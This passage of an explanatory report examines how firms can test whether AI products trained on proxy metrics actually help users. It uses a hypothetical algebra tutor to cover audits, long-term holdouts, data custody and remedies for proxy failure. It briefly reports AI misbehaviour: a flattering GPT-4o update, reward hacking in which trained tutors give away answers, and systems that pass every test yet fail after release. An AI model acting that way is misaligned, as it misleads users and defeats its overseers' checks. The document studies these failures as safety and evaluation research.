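Counting failures throws away information, though, because the release rule also predicts how much good the untested releases should do. In the support example, Schultzberg calculates that they should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If each audit is as precise as the firm's other A/B tests, the average of a year's six audits has a standard error of about 0.16. The firm would have nearly an 80% chance of noticing that the average benefit had fallen to zero, but only about a one-in-three chance of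 noticing that it had halved.

An audit of a bridge assumption has to record the welfare measure as well as the product's own metrics. This requires a large sample, since detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on life satisfaction takes about 6,300 people per arm. Pooling helps here too, because six audits of that size could together detect an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations.

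Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate as an open question. He notes that a firm with many untested releases can collect enough results by auditing a small share of them, while a firm with few has to audit a large share but was saving few trials by leaving them untested.

### Situations a test never reaches

Audits and trials measure averages over what happened while they ran, so they miss harms that depend on situations that didn't come up. Liu shows that two systems can behave identically in every situation an evaluator can create, while one of them fails in a situation that arises only after release. More tests won't help the evaluator tell the safe system from the unsafe one, because both produce the same transcripts.

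A tutor might face such a situation when a frightened pupil asks it, at 2 a.m. before a final exam, whether there is any point in going on. A trial held in supervised lessons will never include that conversation.

If the situation is merely rare, more testing does help. Let ε be the chance that any one trial reaches it. Liu proves that reliable detection takes a number of trials on the order of 1/ε. The reason is simple if the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all miss the situation is (1 − ε)^n, so to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, a firm needs

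n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.001, this is about 3,000 trials. Observing the situation once also isn't enough to show how people fare in it, especially if the tutor handles it well half the time.

The same arithmetic limits what a firm can conclude from seeing no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems that learn by trial and error, gives the upper bound on the failure rate after N trials without a failure as roughly 1 − δ^(1/N), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, a firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 go wrong. If the tutor has 10 million conversations a month, nearly 10,000 of them could still fail.

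The firm can raise ε by staging the situation. If one test conversation in ten involves a pupil in distress, 29 conversations give a 95% chance of including at least one. But someone has to think of the situation first, and an actor's messages may differ from a real pupil's. Liu accepts that behavioural tests help to find faults and estimate risk in the situations they cover. To certify behaviour in other situations, the evaluator needs something more, such as wider tests, limits on how the system can vary, or trustworthy evidence other than its behaviour.

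Release exposes the system to far more situations than any trial, so a firm should treat it as a source of evidence. For the tutor, the firm should give pupils, parents and teachers a way to report harm, and have people read a random sample of conversations as well as the ones that led to complaints.

### Long-term holdouts

Harms that build up slowly need a different design. In a long-term holdout, a small random group of users goes without a change, or a series of changes, for months or years after everyone else has received it.

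Google used a related design to study advertising. Showing more adverts will usually raise revenue in a two-week test, but users who see poor adverts may gradually learn to ignore all adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that this learning is hard to see during the test because its effects are small and the direct effect of showing more adverts shifts with the seasons and with other updates.

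They solved this by keeping the same groups for months and then showing both groups identical adverts. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, they also showed the new adverts to a fresh random set of users each day and compared those users with the people who had been seeing the new adverts all along. Both groups saw the same adverts that day, so only their histories differed.

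People clicked more readily after a period of good adverts and less readily after a period of poor ones. Over two years, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users' experience and the business. They accept that a short A/B test might show that more adverts bring in more money, but call that conclusion misguided in the long run.

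A tutoring firm could use the same design. After a term in which two groups of pupils used different versions of the tutor, the firm could give every pupil the same version for two weeks and compare how often the two groups try a problem before asking for help.

A Facebook experiment shows a similar reversal. For a random group of users, the company removed many of the quality signals from the feed's ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues report that the group was more active by most metrics after one month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than other users after two years.

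The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing, and games that push players hard to spend, so a firm that can run only a few holdouts should probably use them on these kinds of changes. But all of these results compare a business metric with the same metric at a later date, so a match is not evidence that users benefit.

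Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of adverts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used this holdout to measure something closer to welfare. They surveyed 53,166 people from inside and outside the group and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site, but the median price for giving it up was $31.04 with adverts and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

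Adverts seem to make Facebook noticeably worse for its users when judged by time spent, but they make little difference when judged by the price users put on the service. The data don't rule out a cost of about $3 a month, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that time spent is probably a poor proxy here, because adverts may simply send people to other sites. The survey covered only people who were still active, so it would miss anyone the adverts had driven away.

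Holdouts take work to maintain, and if the changes are good, the people held out miss the benefit. Comparing other users with a group that went without two years of updates can show that the updates together did harm, but not which ones were responsible. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing changes in stages, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises running one only to answer a clear question. One such question is "Do pupils who have used this tutor for a year do worse without it?"

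### When to test again

The firm should decide in advance what will prompt a new test, because a team with a rising proxy has every reason to put one off. For the algebra tutor, the list might be:

- The practice score passes 80%, or the firm changes its training method.
- The firm replaces the underlying language model, or starts making a new kind of change, such as sending notifications.
- The model that marks the practice answers gets a new version, prompt or marking scheme.
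- The users change, for example because the firm starts selling to primary schools or most pupils now have another chatbot at home.
- Audited releases do less good than the release rule predicted.
- The practice score keeps rising while the next-day quiz without the tutor stays flat, or experienced teachers say that something is wrong.
- Two years have passed since the last test.

Some of these don't need a full trial. If only the marking model has changed, people can mark the same sample of answers as the old and new versions to see whether the scale has moved. If the firm has recent trials, it can plot the actual effects against the predicted ones. The points should lie around a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and a clear departure means the old relationship no longer holds.

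Unease among teachers belongs on the list, though it is hard to quantify. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something off about the GPT-4o update while the A/B tests looked good.

### Who should hold the data

Firms hold nearly all the evidence of this kind, and outsiders see little of it. The one-month result from Facebook's quality experiment comes from an internal company document that is now in an online archive. In the study of adverts, four of the seven researchers were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company. The finding could still be right, but few outsiders could repeat the study. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, partly because long experiments cost so much.

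A sensible arrangement would split the data between the firm and an outside body, such as a school authority or a university group. The firm has to keep the usage logs and proxy scores to run the product. The outside body could hold the welfare data, choose at random which releases to audit, and keep the list of who got which version. It would link its records to the firm's and publish the result whether or not the firm liked it. It could also contact people who had stopped using the product, who may be more willing to talk to a university than to the company they left.

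This split also keeps the welfare measure out of training, because the firm can't tune the product on exam marks and answers about loneliness it doesn't hold. It protects the privacy of pupils too, who have good reason not to want a software company to know how lonely they are.

The outside body would still depend on the firm for an accurate record of what each user received, so it would need the right to inspect the assignment system and enough engineers to understand it.

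## What to do when the proxy misses welfare

If the outside body reports that the algebra tutor has failed its test, the firm first has to work out how the tutor failed, because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless for another.

| Kind of miss | What the data look like | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak relationship | Practice scores rise and exam marks hardly move | Stop claiming a benefit and look for a better proxy |
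| Reversed sign | Exam marks fall at every step as practice scores rise | Withdraw the change and stop training on the proxy |
| Harm to a subgroup | The average mark rises, but the weakest pupils' marks fall | Give those pupils the old version, or set a minimum that every group must reach |
| Later harm | Marks are up after eight weeks and down after a year | Pause the rollout and judge new versions by the later exam |
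| Failure under strong optimisation | Marks rise until the practice score reaches 70%, then fall | Go back to the version at 70% |

An average change of zero can hide harm to a subgroup. The tutor may have had no effect on any pupil, or it may have raised scores by 2 marks for half the pupils and lowered them by 2 for the other half.

Harm from long use can also look like over-optimisation. If the firm keeps training the tutor during the school year and marks drop in June, pupils may have relied on the tutor for too long, or June's version may give away more answers. The firm can test whether long use is to blame by keeping a random group on September's version all year. If that group's marks also drop, compared with pupils who have no tutor, long use is at least part of the cause.

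### Whether to keep the proxy

A proxy that misses welfare may still be worth keeping, since the alternatives have drawbacks too. Neth defines two measures of the loss from maximising a proxy. Both subtract the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* subtracts it from the true utility of the best feasible state, and *actual proxy loss* subtracts it from the true utility of today's state.

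In Neth's example, utility is x + y and the proxy counts only x. The best state has a utility of 6.644 and the state that maximises the proxy has a utility of 4.248, so the ideal loss is about 2.40. The actual loss is measured from where the world starts. It is about 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6. If the world starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4, the actual loss is about −0.25, which means that maximising the proxy raises utility slightly.

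Neth points out that paying to measure and maximise true utility is better than maximising the proxy if the cost is no more than the ideal loss. But a firm can also leave its product alone, and this option sometimes wins:

| Option | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Maximise the proxy | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Maximise true utility, if measuring costs 1 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
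| Maximise true utility, if measuring costs 3 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

From (3, 3), the firm should do nothing, whether the measurement costs 1 or 3. From (2, 2), the firm should pay for the measurement if the price is 1 and keep the flawed proxy if the price is 3.

Whether a welfare trial is worth its cost depends heavily on the number of users. At the rough figure of $32 a person from the social-media trial, a trial with 6,300 people in each of two groups would cost about $400,000. A firm with a million users would spend 40 cents per user, and would struggle to argue that measuring welfare costs more than the harm it might prevent. A firm with 2,000 users would spend $200 per user, and could well be right to make that argument.

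### Stopping and optimising less

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising the proxy when welfare starts to fall. Neth describes a developer who can't measure true utility but can tell whether it is rising or falling. When it falls, the developer stops, tries to build a better proxy, and starts again. This may never reach the best state, but it avoids a long decline.

Neth's main objection is that people often can't tell whether true utility is rising or falling. Harm may appear late, or something unrelated may be making people worse off while the optimisation helps them. A control group accounts for unrelated causes, since a flu outbreak affects pupils with and without the new tutor alike, but it can't make late harm appear sooner.

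Reversing a change doesn't always undo its effects. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update after three days, but removing a tutor doesn't restore the practice a pupil lost by copying its answers for a year.

A firm can also optimise less from the beginning, though it is hard to know where to stop. In Neth's example, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and stops when it runs out of spare resources can end up only 0.06 below the best possible utility.

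Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that could help to predict this before training. Let r be the proxy reward, w some other score for the same answers, and λ the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Under ideal training on r, the average of w changes by

Cov(w, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the original model's answers. A tutoring firm could therefore collect replies from its untrained tutor, ask teachers to mark them, and predict how training on practice scores would change the teachers' marks.

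Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Proxy reward | Teachers' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Gives away the answer | 1% | 2 | −1 |

Teachers give the untrained tutor an average mark of 0.48. The formula predicts that training would raise this to 0.66 with λ at 1, but lower it to −0.05 with λ at 0.25, where just over half of the replies would give away the answer. So the firm should train the tutor lightly.

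The prediction is reliable only if the sample includes the replies that heavy training would favour. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing the give-away replies, which would make heavy training look safe. The formula also assumes ideal training. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that picking the best of several answers came close to that ideal, but two common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short. If the proxy's sign is reversed, optimising less doesn't solve the problem, because even a small amount of training does harm.

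### Changing the objective

If the proxy leaves out something important, the firm can add it. Neth discusses a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the developer keeps changing the proxy. At each stage, the developer includes the features that add the most and the least true utility per unit of resources, and holds the other features fixed. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small amount of resources adds four times as much utility when used for y as for x, so the developer should move resources from x to y.

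Neth objects that the developer would need to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. The objection is weaker when measurement is expensive but possible. Training may need thousands of scores a day, but the firm could survey pupils' sleep once a term and use the results to correct the objective, for example by penalising late-night sessions.

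Adding features to a weighted sum also lets a large gain in practice scores outweigh a loss of sleep. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid this by describing the developer's intention as a collection of requirements, each with its own measure of failure, set of situations, and threshold for acceptable failure. Once the system meets a threshold, doing better on that requirement earns nothing, so it can't make up for failing another. A tutoring firm could treat results for the weakest quarter of pupils as a separate requirement.

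Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method called proxy-boosting. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed. They prove that it works if a single model could meet every requirement by some margin and each round of training goes well enough. If marks and sleep conflict, there may be no such model. The method also produces a random mixture of models that meets the requirements on average, so some pupils could get a model that doesn't. The guarantee can also take many rounds of training. With ten requirements scored from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem gives about 17,000 rounds as sufficient.

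### Preparing for the worst case

A developer who doesn't know what the proxy leaves out can prepare for many possibilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that an existing system meets. Many rewards fit that description, so the method trains a new system to do as well as possible under whichever of them would give it the lowest score.

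If both rewards are rescaled so that the existing system averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the new system's worst-case score is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new system's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the existing system's. Suppose r is 0.6. A cautious system with P at 1 and χ² at 1.25 has a worst-case score of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5, or +0.2. A bolder system with P at 2 and χ² at 8 has a worst-case score of 1.2 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.4. A developer who trusted the proxy would choose the bolder system, but one who used the worst-case score would choose the cautious one.

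Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also penalises moving away from the existing system. Three of their five tests were:

| Test | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
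| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

This protection can reduce true reward. The new method earned less true reward than the earlier one in three of the five tests and more in the other two. It earned a quarter less in traffic control and about a third less in the language-model test. In the pandemic test, though, the earlier method did worse than the existing system, while the new one did better. Liu and colleagues note that the earlier method had an unrealistic advantage, because its settings were chosen to give the highest true reward, which a real developer wouldn't know.

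The "true" rewards were formulas or, for the language model, a larger model's scores, so the tests didn't measure anyone's welfare. The developer must also choose r before using the method, and the correlation in familiar situations doesn't show what it will be in unfamiliar ones. The method makes most sense where a bad outcome would be much worse than missing out on a good one, as with medical advice.

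### Keeping the values out of the model

Sometimes a developer can measure everything that matters but doesn't know how to weigh it, or users disagree about the weights. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers training a model only to make accurate predictions and applying people's values afterwards.

For example, a model could predict each pupil's chance of failing an exam. Suppose one school thinks missing a struggling pupil is nine times as bad as giving extra help to a pupil who doesn't need it. It should offer help when the chance of failure is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A school with fewer teachers might think it only three times as bad and set the threshold at 25%. Both can use the same model. If the developer had built the nine-to-one weighting into training, the model might have learned to give almost the same score to a pupil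 with a 15% risk and a pupil with a 30% risk, and the second school couldn't have told them apart.

Gans proves that, for any decision of this kind, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good as building them in, provided that building them in makes extra information less valuable to the learner. That condition can fail for some common weightings, so developers need to check it. Gans similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can help when the objective is stable and correct, but makes the model less flexible when objectives are uncertain or likely to change.

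The main objection is that users then have to make good decisions with the predictions. A busy teacher may do better with a plain recommendation than with 30 probabilities, and Gans accepts that building in preferences can be the better choice in such cases. The approach also depends on predicting the right outcomes, because a family can't weigh the tutor's effect on sleep if nobody has measured it.

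### Training on the welfare measure

A firm that already collects exam marks might train its tutor to raise them. This would improve the objective, but the firm could no longer use the marks as an independent check.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much training on the exam improves the tutors and how much it weakens the test. In this made-up example, the firm builds tutors until one passes the exam test:

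| | Exam kept out of training | Trained on the exam, and it helps a lot | Trained on the exam, and tutors mostly learn exam tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors that really help pupils | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Helpful tutors that pass | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Other tutors that pass | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Passing tutors that really help | 67% | 80% | 40% |

Keeping the exam out of training makes the test informative, but only 24% of tutors then pass, so the firm has to build about four on average to get one that does. If it trains on the exam, the first tutor passes. That tutor is more likely to help pupils in one case and less likely in the other, and the firm can't tell from the exam which case it is in. Training on the exam can therefore be the right decision, but the firm needs another measure to find out whether it was.

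Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding back whole requirements from training, just as developers hold back examples. They show how many held-back requirements are needed to check a finished system. Suppose a tutor violates more than a tenth of the requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the firm draws 60 requirements at random and tests each on 35 new examples, the tutor has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

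The guarantee applies only to a system the firm finalized before the test. If the firm uses the results to choose or improve a tutor, it needs new requirements or an analysis that accounts for that selection. Sixty versions of the same algebra quiz would add little, because they all leave the same things untested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test.

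A firm rarely has 60 distinct welfare measures, so it probably can't get this guarantee. But it can still divide up the measures it has. It could train on the next-day quiz, use the end-of-term exam to choose between versions, and leave the following year's exam, pupils' sleep and their considered judgements with the outside body for the final test.

### What the firm can still claim

After a failed test, the firm can truthfully say that pupils solve more practice problems with its tutor. It should add that their exam marks didn't improve, because most parents would take the practice figure as a sign of learning. If the tutor helped only up to a practice score of 70%, the firm can claim a benefit for the version that reached that score but not for later ones. If the tutor harmed the weakest quarter of pupils, any claim about the average should mention that harm.

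When nobody has run a test, anyone who claims a benefit should have to provide evidence for it. "There is no evidence of harm" means very little if nobody has looked for harm. The same standard applies to critics, who can't call a product harmful just because its developer optimises engagement.

Releasing a product is a different decision from advertising a benefit. If every firm had to prove a benefit before release, few ordinary products would reach the market. Board games, for example, are sold without trials to show that they improve people's lives. Small firms would find the requirement hardest to meet. So it is reasonable to require less evidence of benefit for a product that adults choose for themselves and can easily give up. The standard should be higher for a tutor that a school assigns to every pupil, or for a companion chatbot that lonely people may find hard to leave.

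When the stakes are high enough to justify a test, the developer should be responsible for running it. The developer makes money from the product, decides who gets which version, and can randomise a release at little extra cost. A parent who suspects that the tutor is harming her daughter can't run such a test. A small firm that can't afford one can instead make no claim about benefit.

### What users are owed

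Users should be able to find out what the firm trains its product to increase, whether anyone has tested the product's effect on people, and what the results were. If a test shows harm, the firm should tell the people who used that version, even if it has already withdrawn the version. A pupil who spent the year with a tutoring product that lowered marks needs to know in time to get other help before the next exam.

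The firm should also offer users an alternative, such as an earlier version or a mode that gives only hints. It may need to withdraw some products gradually. In the four-week trial of companion chatbots, many people wanted extra time to say goodbye, so shutting one down suddenly could hurt the users the firm is trying to protect.

Harm to a minority is harder to deal with because fixing it may take something away from everyone else. Neth notes that the features in the model can stand for different people's well-being. The theorem about neglected features then implies that if the proxy leaves out some people's well-being, and that well-being competes with the proxy for resources, full optimisation pushes it as low as it can go. Neth also compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement plausibly gives something to those the proxy leaves out.

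The firm can sometimes avoid the trade-off by treating groups differently. Suppose the new tutor raises marks by 1.5 for three-quarters of pupils and lowers them by 2 for the weakest quarter. The average gain is about 0.6 marks, which is above the half mark the firm counts as a benefit. If the weakest quarter keep the old tutor, the average gain rises to about 1.1 and nobody is worse off.

To give the old tutor only to the pupils whom the new one would harm, the firm has to know in advance who they are. If it checks many subgroups, one may appear harmed by chance, just as it may find a false effect by checking many measures. The firm should therefore confirm the harm with new pupils before it splits the product permanently. If the harm looks serious, the firm can move the group back to the old tutor while it checks.

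If the firm can't separate the groups, someone has to decide whether the gains justify the losses. People can reasonably disagree about this, but a large loss to pupils who are already struggling should usually count for more than small gains to pupils who are doing well. Pupils and parents from the group that loses should have a say in the decision.

### Caution and delay

The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths are a good argument for caution, because many people took them before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths. AI products can also reach millions of people within days, and some possible harms, such as lost skills, may take years to repair.

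But delay can harm people too. If Penda, the clinic chain in Nairobi, had waited for a trial large enough to settle whether its AI tool prevents treatment failures, its patients would have gone without whatever good the tool does.

A simple calculation helps to separate the argument against delay from an argument against testing. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of making each user better off by 1 unit a year and a 30% chance of making them worse off. It will be on the market for five years, and a test takes six months and always gives the right answer. The expected total effect per user would be:

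| Policy | If a bad product costs 1 unit a year | If a bad product costs 4 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release it and never test | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Test first, then release it if it passes | +3.15 | +3.15 |
| Release it and test at the same time, then withdraw it if it fails | +3.35 | +2.9 |

Releasing without a test is the worst policy in both columns. Concern about delay is a good reason to release the product during the test, but only if the harm is likely to be small. With these numbers, testing first is better if a bad product does more than about 2.3 units of harm a year.

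The calculation leaves out the cost of the test and the small control group that has to wait. It also assumes that harm stops when the firm withdraws the product. If six months with a bad tutor set a pupil back for two years, releasing a bad tutor during the test would do four times as much harm as the calculation assumes, even if the firm withdrew it the day the results came in. With the smaller harm of 1 unit a year, this would reduce the expected effect from +3.35 to +2.9, and testing first would be the better choice.
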